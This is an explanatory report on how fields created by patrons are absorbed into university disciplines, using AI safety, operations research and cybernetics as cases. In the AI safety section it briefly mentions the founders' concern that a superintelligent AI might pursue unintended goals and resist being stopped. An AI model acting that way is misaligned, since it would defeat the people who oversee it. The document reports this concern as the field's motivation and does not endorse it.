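# Absorption of patron-created fields into mainstream disciplines and the prospects of AI safety

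## Patrons, fields and disciplines

Governments and foundations sometimes fund a new field of research for a practical purpose, such as winning a war or controlling a dangerous technology. Established university disciplines often adopt part of what the field produces, a process called absorption in this report. The field's methods may spread widely without its original purpose, so observers can disagree about whether the field succeeded or disappeared. AI safety, the research meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, is a current example. Donors built much of the field outside universities, and computer scientists now work on many of its problems.

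In this report, a patron is a foundation, donor or government body that pays for a field to exist because it wants to serve some purpose, which is the field's mission. A field is a recognisable community of researchers working on a shared set of problems, with or without university departments. A specialty is a smaller research community, within one discipline or between several, whose members share problems and cite one another. A discipline is a field that controls its own departments, degrees, academic posts and standards of good work. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use "field" and "discipline" interchangeably and call AI safety a discipline, though they invite readers who reserve that word for communities with their own departments to read "field" instead. The stricter usage suits a discussion of absorption, because departments and posts are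 much of what an established discipline has and researchers in a new field want.

### How a discipline reproduces itself

In *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, the sociologist Jacobs (2021) defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study that many colleges and universities have established as a degree-granting department. The definition builds on a cycle in which, for example, physics departments hire people with physics doctorates, who then train the next generation of physicists. In 2009, more than 850 American institutions offered degrees in physics, while only 87 offered them in astronomy and another 32 in astrophysics. A university can do without an astronomy department much more easily than a physics department. By this definition, astronomy is therefore less secure than physics despite its age and prestige, because intellectual standing alone does not make a field a discipline.

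Jacobs takes the idea of an "internal labor market" from the social theorist Stephen Turner. A discipline has one when its departments normally hire people with degrees in that discipline. Turner calls disciplines "cartels" because they shut out job-seekers trained outside them, but he also recognizes that people with the same training can judge one another's work and whether the training itself is rigorous. Jacobs adds a condition Turner leaves out, that before such a market can exist, a field's advocates have to persuade universities across the country to open departments, and universities tend to copy one another. A field broad enough for nearly every campus therefore has a large advantage over a narrow one.

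Journals and scholarly associations complete this system. In peer review, other specialists judge a paper before a journal publishes it, so hiring committees can treat publication as a sign of quality. According to an essay in Harvard Magazine, even the strongest independent scholar has to build a reputation alone, without the collective authority that backs the weakest credentialed professional. The essay grants that the system maintains quality and protects researchers from outside interference, but argues that the benefits go only to the professionals.

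Academics move between disciplines more often than the word "cartel" suggests. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, in *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, traced 107,039 tenure-track academics at American universities between 2011 and 2023 and found that 37% worked in a field other than that of their doctorate. That figure comes from dividing the academy into 116 fields, and it falls to 17% with ten broad domains. Computer science, the discipline that matters most for AI safety, took 28% of its faculty from outside. People who changed field took an average of 7.1 years to reach a first tenure-track post, compared with 5.4 for those who stayed.

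### What a patron can buy

Social scientists' choice of topic tends to follow the funding, as Raymond Mack conceded with some embarrassment in a 1969 essay that Jacobs recalls. Mack's examples were medical sociology and the study of poverty. A patron can therefore assemble a field quite quickly. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, reviewed earlier attempts to do so for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that became AI safety's main donor. He concluded that most of the obvious methods had been tried and often worked. Patrons had paid for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

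A patron cannot immediately create the loop in which departments train people in a subject and then hire them. No one yet holds a doctorate in the new subject, so no department can insist on hiring someone who does. The few senior people able to referee papers mostly hold degrees in something else. Even an endowed professorship is usually in another discipline's department. Jacobs (2014), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, observes that successful interdisciplinary fields soon acquire national meetings, peer-reviewed journals and specialisms of their own, but typically lack control of faculty hiring. Turner thinks this lack explains why interdisciplinary efforts so often fail. Researchers who depend on a grant risk losing their posts if the patron loses interest, while those who depend on a neighbouring department have to meet its standards for good work.

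Some patron-funded fields get past this stage. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, is the case Muehlhauser examined most thoroughly. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, whose journal soon led the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971 that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The new field filled a gap in medical education. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Doctors had written no textbooks for such courses, so students learned from the bioethicists' books. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky", which is a reason to doubt that other funders could repeat their success by copying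 them.

### What passes into a discipline

Absorption occurs when a field's methods, people, name or mission pass into an established discipline. These can pass separately, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

Methods are the techniques, mathematical tools and ways of measuring that a field develops. They pass into the discipline when researchers with no connection to the field use them routinely, often without knowing where they came from. People pass when the discipline's departments hire them or train their students. The field's name passes when it appears in courses, conference sessions and job advertisements. The mission passes only if people in the discipline keep choosing problems to serve the purpose the patron paid for. This is the hardest to observe, because the same paper can serve several purposes and authors have every reason to mention whichever one funders like.

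A count of new posts or new titles is poor evidence that anyone's research has changed. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared what academics published before and after they took a post outside the field of their doctorate. In 77.5% of cases the topic did not change. These academics had either already been working on the new department's topics or continued with their old ones after arriving. Only 20% switched topics.

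Suppose a foundation, alarmed by the collapse of several old dams, pays for a field called dam safety science. Its researchers discover how to locate hidden cracks from tiny vibrations in a wall. Civil engineers adopt the technique, then aircraft makers, then firms that test wind turbines, and within fifteen years every engineering student learns it. Satisfied, the foundation stops its grants. The institute closes, and its staff take well-paid jobs in aviation. Nobody checks the old dams, because their owners are poor rural districts that cannot pay. The field's methods have spread and most of its people have found jobs, but its name and mission have disappeared.

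### Three standards of success

Whether dam safety science succeeded depends on the standard. Judged by how widely its methods are used, it did better than almost any field could hope to. But the dams are as likely to fail as before, and the field did not keep institutions of its own. If a government inspectorate had bought the sensors and repaired the dams, the field would have solved its patron's problem and still lost its institute.

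Actual cases split in the same way. Jacobs points to schools of education, which brought together researchers from many backgrounds to work on a social problem. The schools have lasted a century, and the shortfalls they study persist. AIDS research took nearly the opposite course. Laboratory scientists and epidemiologists used the training of their existing specialisms, the former to develop drug combinations that suppress the virus and the latter to map its spread. Jacobs doubts that a separate department of AIDS studies would have been the best answer.

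Each standard has a weakness. Wide use is easy to count, but a method may be popular for reasons unrelated to the mission. The aircraft makers' interest in cracks, for example, did not help the dams. Institutions preserve people who are free to work on a neglected problem, but they can also outlive their usefulness. Better handling of the problem is what the patron paid for, and measuring it would settle most arguments, but this is difficult even with dams. It is far more difficult when the field exists to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, because a decade without one could mean either that the research had worked or that the danger had not yet arrived.

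### AI safety and its donors

The worry behind AI safety is older than the field. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines grew more capable, they came closer to a catastrophic dominance. The field's founders applied this worry to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argued that such a system might pursue goals that nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users do intend. The early centres of this work were outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten smarter-than-human AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which describes itself as the first organisation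 to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*. Its founding money came mainly from a private donation, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did not found his centre at the University of California, Berkeley, until 2016. Most academics had long regarded the subject as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

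Much of the money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which according to GiveWell (2017) began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its renaming announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work in the area from 2015 and says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". This is more plausible as a claim about the field's scale than about its origin, since MIRI was by then fifteen years old. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building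 of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. One recent grant of $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, an open attempt to recruit from an established discipline. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked the chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether research groups such as the non-profit Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, and he replied that they clearly would not.

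This field's early centres already fare differently under the three standards. The Future of Humanity Institute records that Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts, and that it closed on 16 April 2024. The institute was based at Oxford but did not control its own posts, which is the weakness Jacobs describes. Yet by its own account, topics that once struggled at the edge of a single philosophy department are now studied in leading AI companies, government agencies and specialised academic centres. People who helped to build the field disagree sharply about whether the problem itself is better handled. MIRI states that its efforts failed and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. Berger told Smith that the early bets "have aged really well". Neither is a neutral judge, and they are addressing slightly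 different questions. MIRI is assessing whether the danger has receded, while Berger is assessing whether the donors were right to take it seriously so early.

People also disagree about what the mission is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover every research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They also document that safety researchers often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the broad definition, a computer scientist who makes a medical system more reliable is carrying out the mission, but under the narrow one, she may be using the field's methods for something else, perhaps very worthwhile, that doesn't address the founders' problem. Much of the argument about absorption depends on which definition is used.

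### Why these historical cases

Operations research, cybernetics, cognitive science and area studies are useful comparisons for AI safety because patrons supported each field for their own reasons, and established disciplines were close enough to absorb its work. These fields are old enough for the results to be visible, whereas AI safety's interaction with computer science is still going on. Disciplines absorbed different parts of each field, so comparing the fields can test whether methods, people, name and mission are absorbed separately.

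The comparison is limited because the patron of operations research was the military, not a philanthropy. Armed forces commission research that they intend to use, and in wartime they may learn within months whether the advice was good. A foundation worried about superintelligence depends on companies and governments to act on its researchers' findings, and it may wait many years to learn whether their advice was good. Operations research is therefore a better guide to the safety work that governments and AI companies now pay for than to the work that early donors funded.

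The choice of cases is also biased. Some part of all four fields survived in the disciplines, so they are no guide to how often a patron's field gets that far. Muehlhauser's survey includes two fields that met hostility instead, cryonics (the freezing of bodies in hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology. Their advocates sought public support before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists became their adversaries, and Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that these quarrels stunted cryonics and nanotechnology.

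## Operations research from wartime service to academic mathematics, 1937–2003

Operations research applies scientific methods to the running of large organisations. It began in Britain, where it is called operational research. Kirby (2003), in *Operational Research in War and Peace*, traces it to the country's need in the late 1930s for a defence against German bombers. Radar could detect the bombers, but the air force still had to learn how to use the detections in combat. The historian William Thomas, in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), explains that "operational" research originally meant this work, as opposed to developing equipment in laboratories.

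### Scientists at headquarters

In August 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett assembled a group of scientists at the British Army's Anti-Aircraft Command to get better results from the mechanical predictors that helped crews aim guns at bombers. The group, informally called "Blackett's Circus", became a model for many others, according to *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography from INFORMS, the field's main American professional society. Radar work had taken most of the available physicists, so biologists and physiologists later made up much of the group.

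By early 1941 the armed services had found such research useful for ordinary military decisions, and they set up groups that worked directly for senior officers. Thomas writes that the members included lawyers, actuaries and schoolteachers as well as scientists and engineers. The groups mostly gathered evidence on whether existing tactics worked, and did little mathematical modelling. In the United States, the Antisubmarine Operations Research Group analysed data from the war against German submarines.

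Mathematical study of naval tactics predated these groups. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes how Appleyard, an electrical engineer serving as a naval officer in the First World War, analysed how best to defend ships in convoy. The Admiralty printed his calculation early in 1918 and ignored it. Unlike Blackett's groups, Appleyard seems to have had no commander waiting for his answer.

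### The convoy calculation

Blackett's best-known study concerned the size of merchant convoys in the Atlantic. Royal Navy doctrine favoured small convoys, and part of the case against it was geometrical. If 36 ships sail in a square and each takes up one unit of area, the square has sides of 6 units and a perimeter of 24. Six escorting warships must then each watch 4 units of the perimeter. Combining two such convoys into one square of 72 ships doubles the area, but each side grows only by a factor of the square root of two, to about 8.5 units. The perimeter therefore grows by only 41%, to about 33.9 units.

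The twelve escorts now have about 2.8 units each to watch. Alternatively, nine could guard the edge slightly more closely than before, and the navy could send the other three elsewhere. Because escorts patrol some distance outside the ships, the proportional increase is even smaller.

Blackett examined the records and concluded that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size, according to a book review from the Naval Submarine League. Larger convoys therefore lost a smaller share of their ships. If each convoy loses one ship, two convoys of 36 lose two ships out of 72, while a single convoy of 72 loses one. Before advising the navy, Blackett asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross in. The navy accepted his recommendation to use larger convoys, and losses fell sharply.

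*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report on the antisubmarine war, gives figures from American analysts' study of 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed a dangerous part of the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average sinkings per convoy | Average escorts |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 30–49 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 50–69 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

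The analysts also give a total of 160 sinkings, or 1.4 per convoy. The averages in the table differ, probably because they leave out stragglers (ships that had fallen behind). Either way, a ship in the largest convoys faced about a third of the risk of one in the smallest.

These losses support Blackett's conclusion but do not test his geometric argument, because the large convoys had almost the same number of escorts as the small ones. Each escort therefore had a longer stretch to guard, yet losses per convoy did not rise. The American analysts explained this differently. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could cross only three or four columns of ships, so extra columns gave a submarine no more targets per salvo. Grouping ships also left fewer separate targets for a submarine to find. The rule did not hold below a certain convoy size, though. In American attacks on Japanese convoys,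 sinkings rose from 0.23 for a ship sailing alone to 1.07 for a convoy of ten.

Losses also depended on escorts and air cover. Each submarine in an attacking pack sank an average of 0.88 ships when a convoy had one to four escorts, and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. On days when submarines were in contact with a convoy, they torpedoed 0.60 ships a day if it had air cover and 1.75 if it did not. The fall in losses after Blackett's advice therefore had more than one possible cause.

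The analysts also asked when a navy should not use convoys. Ships waited in port for a convoy to form and then sailed at the speed of the slowest ship. In a sample of American coastal trade, these delays cut the cargo carried to 69% of what the ships could have carried sailing independently. On the analysts' assumptions about losses, convoying delivered more cargo in total only if the war lasted more than about seven months. The analysis did not need difficult mathematics, but it did need people who knew how ships spent their time in port.

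### Military contracts and linear programming

After 1945 many veterans of the wartime groups wanted to take the work into civilian life. Some imagined a profession that would absorb market research, cost accounting and time-and-motion studies. Ellis Johnson ran the US Army's Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University managed under contract. Thomas reports that in 1951 Johnson proposed an operations research group at the White House to deal with "national political objectives".

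The armed forces also paid for more abstract work. In the summer of 1948 the economist Kenneth Arrow visited the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation funded by the US Air Force. He, David Blackwell and Abraham Girshick extended sequential analysis, a wartime theory of when an inspector has tested enough of a batch of goods to stop. Discussions at RAND about how to measure the national interest also led Arrow to his "impossibility theorem", which became a foundation of the mathematical study of voting. Economists and political scientists went on to use these ideas for purposes that had little to do with war.

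Linear programming became the best known of the new methods. It finds the best way to allocate limited resources when gains and resource use are proportional to the amounts chosen. In 1947, George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised the simplex method, the standard way of solving such problems.

Suppose a glassworks makes windscreens and window panes. A batch of windscreens needs one hour at the furnace and two hours of cutting, and earns £300. A batch of panes needs one hour of each and earns £200. The works has 8 furnace hours and 12 cutting hours. If it makes x batches of windscreens and y batches of panes, the problem is:

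Maximise 300x + 200y, subject to x + y ≤ 8, 2x + y ≤ 12, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 8). Because everything is proportional, at least one of the best plans lies at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, only in directions that improve the result.

The simplex method starts at (0, 0), where the works earns nothing. Windscreens earn more per batch than panes, so the method first increases x, the number of batches of windscreens. There is enough furnace time for 8 batches but only enough cutting time for 6, so it reaches (6, 0), where the works earns £1,800. Each batch of panes needs an hour of cutting, which means making half a batch fewer windscreens. The works gains £200 from the panes and loses £150 from the windscreens, so the method adds panes until furnace time also runs out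 at (4, 4), where the works earns £2,000. Both neighbouring corners earn less, so the method stops. A manager could do this on paper for two products, but the same procedure works with thousands of variables, where nobody could draw the region.

Operations research at the British glassmaker Pilkington combined theory and fieldwork. Dyson, in *Operational Research in Seven Decades*, recalls joining the company in 1964 and working on how to cut about 100 sizes of windscreen from around four sizes of sheet with the least waste. The computers of the day could not consider the many thousands of possible cutting patterns together. The solution was to start with a few patterns, solve a smaller problem to find one new pattern that would reduce the waste, add it, and repeat. The patterns then had to be sequenced so that half-finished orders did not pile up in the warehouse. The exact method for sequencing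 could handle only about 20 patterns, so Dyson and his colleagues used an approximate one that might waste some glass.

Linear programming, inventory theory and queueing theory did not originate under the name of operations research, but the profession had adopted all three by the mid-1950s. Thomas thinks that without that adoption they might have stayed at the edges of mathematics, statistics and economics.

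### How theorems came to earn promotion

The profession soon had its own institutions. In 1948 British practitioners founded the Operational Research Club, which later became the OR Society. In America the journal *Operations Research* began in 1952, and *Management Science* followed a year or so later. OR/MS Today's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009) records that Ackoff, a philosopher of science, and his colleagues founded one of the first university departments of operations research after moving to the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland in 1951. Other engineering and business schools created groups and programmes as companies began to want trained analysts.

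Business schools had a further reason to be interested, because their teaching was largely vocational and a "science of managing" promised them higher standing within the university. *Drift or Shift?* (Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp, 2003) notes that influential reports for the Ford and Carnegie foundations, published in 1959, popularised the idea. The foundations wanted better management education, whereas the wartime work had been meant to get ships across an ocean.

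A young lecturer in one of these schools who can write only one paper this year could spend months in a warehouse, combining several known methods into a solution that might save the company a lot of money. But the methods are not new, a referee cannot repeat the work, and the answer may not apply to any other warehouse. She could instead take a published model of a warehouse, relax one of its assumptions and prove a more general result, which a referee can check at a desk.

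*The OR/MS Ecosystem* (Sodhi and Tang, 2008) describes how universities came to reward theoretical work more than applied work ("MS" stands for management science, many business schools' name for the same subject). Journal editors favoured general, provable results. Business schools counted papers in the leading journals when they hired and promoted people, so they tended to appoint those who had written that kind of paper. The new appointees taught what they knew, and in time they refereed and edited the journals. Reisman and Kirschnick, in *Research Strategies Used by OR/MS Workers*, found that the most common process in theoretical papers of 1992 was "ripple", their term for the incremental extension of earlier work.

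Practitioners, meanwhile, had less and less reason to read the journals. In a 1999 survey that Sodhi and Tang cite, fewer than a quarter of the practitioners in INFORMS thought its two flagship journals were relevant to them. Even *Interfaces*, a journal meant for practice, had only two practitioners on its 26-member editorial board. Sodhi and Tang compare the result to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing course alone. A school that rewarded fieldwork would have to explain why its lecturers published less, and a lecturer who did fieldwork at a school that didn't reward it might lose their job.

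Dyson gives an example from his own career. In the early 1980s the manager of a peat bog near Manchester asked him how to raise its output. Dyson worked with the manager and staff to list what affected output and judge how easily they could change each factor. The OR Society gave his paper on the project a prize for applied work, but academics hardly ever cited it.

### Ackoff's charge and the natural drift

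Ackoff, a former president of the Operations Research Society of America and co-author of one of the field's first textbooks, was its most prominent critic by the 1970s. In two 1979 papers he held academic operations research and the professional societies mainly responsible for the field's decline, and accepted a share of the blame because he had helped to start both. In a passage reproduced in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), he wrote that by the mid-1960s most American courses in operations research were taught by people who "had never practised it". Once the field had won acceptance, he wrote, "Survival, stability and respectability took precedence over development".

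Ackoff (1979), in *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, blamed academic work for three changes in practice: organisations had dispersed their operations research, displaced the people who did it, and the field had lost its mixture of disciplines. He thought managers had come to associate the field with algorithms, though it had once been valued for its ability to work out what a problem was, solve it and see the solution through. In his view, analysts now looked for situations that suited their techniques.

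Ackoff objected to the usual approach to operations research as well as to bad teaching. According to Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, he called this approach "predict and prepare" because analysts forecast a future and then calculated the best response to it. He thought organisations could often change their futures instead, and that their most important difficulties were "messes", tangles of connected problems in which people disagreed about the aim. An algorithm that maximises a quantity is little help when people cannot agree which quantity matters. Ackoff wanted analysts to help people plan for themselves.

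Looking back after two decades, Pidd agreed with Ackoff that messes needed new methods, and British researchers developed several under the name "soft OR". But he thought Ackoff was probably wrong that heavily mathematical work would have little strategic use. Ackoff's complaint about teaching also applied less to Britain, where most graduate programmes already included projects inside organisations. Hansen (1989) replied to Ackoff more bluntly that the classical approach, based on mathematical programming, was still valid.

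Thomas suggests that operations research might not have kept its vitality without its mathematical techniques, a view that is hard to reconcile with Ackoff's account. Postwar enthusiasts, he argues, promised too much. They underestimated how good existing managers and consultants already were, and so struggled to show what a general scientific adviser could add. The mathematical techniques applied to fewer decisions but were clearly new and useful.

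Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993), in *The Natural Drift*, divided operations research into three activities. Management consulting solves a client's problem with standard methods. Management science produces new results for other researchers. Management engineering solves practical problems by adapting existing tools in fundamentally new ways. They argued that management engineering was the original spirit of the field, and that it had remained underdeveloped as people moved towards the other two. Dyson's windscreens are a fair example of what they feared losing. They thought the usual complaint about too much theory and too little practice missed the point, because the field could have plenty of both and still have very few people carrying ideas between them.

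### What the journals contained

If theory gradually replaced practice, the change should be visible in the journals. In *The Devolution of OR/MS*, Reisman and Kirschnick (1994) classified articles on a five-point scale from theory to application. They compared 1962 with 1992 for *Operations Research* and *Management Science*, and 1972 with 1992 for *Interfaces*, which began in 1971. In 1962, "untested theory" already filled more than half of the space in *Operations Research* and *Management Science*, and "true applications" filled only 30%.

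Later writers disagree about what happened next. Sodhi and Tang say the study shows that pages of untested theory "grew dramatically" by 1992 while pages of true applications fell. Denizel and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that little had changed, since theory still took up more than half of the space and applications less than a third. Both could be accurate, because theory's share could have grown substantially while staying above half. But the study compared only two volumes, thirty years apart, which is weak evidence of a steady trend.

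Denizel and colleagues therefore drew their own sample of 300 articles, 100 from each of three periods, from six major journals, three North American and three European. They sorted the articles into Corbett and Van Wassenhove's three categories by asking, for example, whether the authors had worked with a real organisation and used its data. Two of the researchers and an outsider independently classified 30 of the articles, and each pair agreed on 77% to 83% of them. The table shows the share classified as management science, the theoretical category.

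| Location of first author | 1958–62 | 1978–82 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 76.7% | 68.5% | 69.8% |
| United Kingdom | 20.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Other countries | 75.0% | 86.7% | 57.1% |

North American research shows no shift towards theory over these forty years. The theoretical share fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Britain started with a very different balance of theory and applications and may have been moving towards theory at the end of the period, while other countries moved towards applications. But the British figures rest on only 39 articles, and the apparent rise in theory was not statistically significant.

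Denizel and colleagues argue that American research shifted abruptly to theory soon after the war, but the main weakness of their study is that its sample begins in 1958, after the shift. For the earlier years they rely on another researcher's observation that most papers in the 1952 volume of *Operations Research* dealt with applications. Ackoff's 1957 description of American operations research as "very largely methods-and-technique oriented" supports their chronology and is hard to reconcile with his later claim that the decline began in the mid-1960s.

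Where the authors worked poses a more serious problem for him. In 1958–62, people outside universities wrote 42.5% of the North American articles, and 77% of theirs were theoretical, about the same share as for academics. These people did not need to publish theory to win academic promotion. Military-funded institutes such as RAND, which employed mathematicians to do theory, may explain some of this, though the study does not separate them from other employers. By the late 1990s academics outnumbered other authors by more than six to one, and 74% of academics' articles were theoretical, compared with 43% of the rest. University incentives therefore explain why theory remained prevalent better than they explain how it became so.

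Journals are also an imperfect record of practice. A company that has found a cheaper way to cut glass has no reason to tell its competitors, and Pilkington kept Dyson's doctoral thesis secret for seven years. British analysts more often worked for public bodies or whole industries, which made their results easier to publish. Secrecy may therefore explain some of the difference between the countries.

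### Airlines and supply chains

Defenders of the field can point to the everyday use of its methods. Sodhi and Tang call revenue management in airlines almost synonymous with operations research. Suppose a flight has one seat left and a passenger offers £100 for it now, but the airline thinks a business traveller may want it later for £300. The airline should refuse the £100 if the chance of selling the seat for £300 is above one in three. A real airline has to make such choices for many fares and connecting flights at once, and revise them as bookings arrive.

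Hotels have adopted the same models. Manufacturers and retailers use software based on operations research to plan their supply chains. Sodhi and Tang cite a ten-year study in which information systems that made heavy use of these methods tended to bring companies higher profits and market share.

These successes show that mathematical work was useful, but Ackoff had not quite denied that. As Pidd points out, he accepted the value of tactical work such as scheduling and complained that the field was absent from larger questions. Of the 42 finalist articles for the Edelman Prize, the field's main award for applications, between 1990 and 1999, 29 dealt purely with day-to-day operations. Judges chose these articles for their success, so we can also learn little from them about ordinary projects. Still, Pidd counts the large optimisation models behind dynamic pricing as strategic, and pricing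 is important to airlines.

### Methods, people, name and mission

The methods spread most completely. Marketing, finance and logistics adopted them so thoroughly that, according to Sodhi and Tang, outsiders no longer connect them with operations research, which threatens the field's identity. Sodhi and Tang also worry that untrained users of the software will get bad results and blame the field.

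Many operations researchers also came to work under other job titles. A commission on the future of practice, set up by the OR Society in 1983, described several possible outcomes in its 1986 report. In one, which it called "absorption", analysts would move into marketing, finance or logistics departments and do the same work under other titles. The commission thought it more likely that central groups would survive by continually finding new problems. Pidd later judged absorption the closest to what had happened in Britain. Privatisation broke up the large groups in coal, steel and energy, and other companies closed theirs to cut costs. By 2000 his graduates at Lancaster University were in great demand, mostly for jobs such as business analyst, credit analyst and consultant.

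The British closures weaken Ackoff's explanation for dispersion. British research had stayed much closer to practice than American research, but British companies dispersed their analysts anyway. Research for the OR Society attributed most of the closures to competitive pressure and privatisation, and found that some groups had been poor at selling their services within the company.

Operations researchers in universities were more likely to keep their posts than their independence. In 1991 the body that accredits American business schools dropped operations research from the required core of the MBA, and schools including Chicago, Harvard and Stanford removed it from theirs. The accreditor reversed its decision in 2003. At Wharton and the University of California, Los Angeles, academics in the subject ended up in departments that combined it with other fields. Sodhi and Tang note that such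 mergers bring researchers closer to applications but reduce their control over hiring, courses and admissions, which Jacobs treats as the mark of a discipline.

The field's name survived in journals, societies and British government departments but faded elsewhere. Large groups in those departments were still thriving under it around 2000. The OR Society had about 3,000 members and INFORMS about 10,000. Neither had grown much in twenty years, although demand for the field's skills had apparently increased.

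The armed forces got the wartime help they had paid for, often within months, and that purpose ended with the war. Thomas judges that Johnson and his contemporaries mostly failed in their larger ambition, which was to put scientific advisers beside the people who make the highest decisions. Ackoff had wanted the field to take on poverty and national planning, and he advised residents of a poor Black neighbourhood in Philadelphia on rebuilding it. He stayed away from the American societies' meetings for at least twenty years. "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me", he wrote of the field in a 1987 article that OR/MS Today quotes.

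## Cybernetics and cognitive science, 1943–2019

Cybernetics, like operations research, grew partly out of the problem of shooting down bombers. While Blackett's group was helping British gun crews, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was working in the United States on a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun. The historical essay *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* traces his central idea, the feedback loop, partly to research on hitting moving aircraft. In 1948 Wiener named the new subject after the Greek word for a steersman, who watches where the boat is heading and keeps correcting its course. He thought the same principle explained control in animals and machines, and his colleagues extended it to societies. Unlike operations researchers, who had started from a client's problem, cyberneticians started from a principle and looked for places where it held.

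### Negative feedback

In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a paper on purposeful behaviour. Such behaviour is puzzling because the goal lies in the future yet seems to shape what an animal does now. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, explains that the three wanted to account for it with ordinary causes alone. Their solution was negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a goal and acts to reduce it. Because the system responds to a gap that already exists, the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

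Suppose a thermostat controls both a heater and a cooler, checks a room once a minute, and aims for 20 degrees. At each check it moves the temperature towards the target by k times the gap. If the gap was e, the new gap is therefore:

(1 − k) × e

Suppose the room starts at 12 degrees, 8 below the target. With k at 0.5, the gap halves each minute, to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. With k at 1.5, the thermostat overshoots, and the room goes from 8 degrees too cold to 4 too hot, 2 too cold and 1 too hot, but it still settles. With k at 2.5, each correction is so large that the gap grows, and the room swings from 8 degrees too cold to 12 too hot, 18 too cold and 27 too hot. The room settles only if k is between 0 and 2. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that a cold room turns on the cooler, k is negative and the gap grows at every check, which engineers call positive feedback.

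Somebody has to choose k for a thermostat, but the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that found workable settings by itself. Each of its four linked units had a needle that had to stay within limits. Whenever a needle went out of range, its unit switched at random to another setting, and kept switching until the whole machine settled. A thermostat built this way would abandon a k of 2.5 once the room's temperature went out of range, and try other values until it reached one between 0 and 2. Ashby showed that a machine could adapt to its surroundings without containing any description of them.

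The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts wrote the other founding paper of 1943. They described a simplified nerve cell that fires only when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A cell with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs are active, which is the logical operation "and". With a threshold of one, the cell computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such cells could compute any logical function, which made it possible to think of brains and computers as the same kind of machine.

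### The Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences on these ideas between March 1946 and April 1953, nine at a New York hotel and the last in Princeton. McCulloch chaired them all. Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised them for the foundation, wanted scientists from different disciplines to learn to talk to one another, and in 1949 he called this perhaps the most urgent need of the era. This was the foundation's mission, and it was unusually broad because it did not call for a specific result such as a better gun or a cure.

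The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* lists a core group of 21 at the first meeting, including Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. Most participants came from neurology or psychology. Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended. Nobody published proceedings of the first five conferences, so accounts of them depend heavily on what participants remembered, sometimes decades later.

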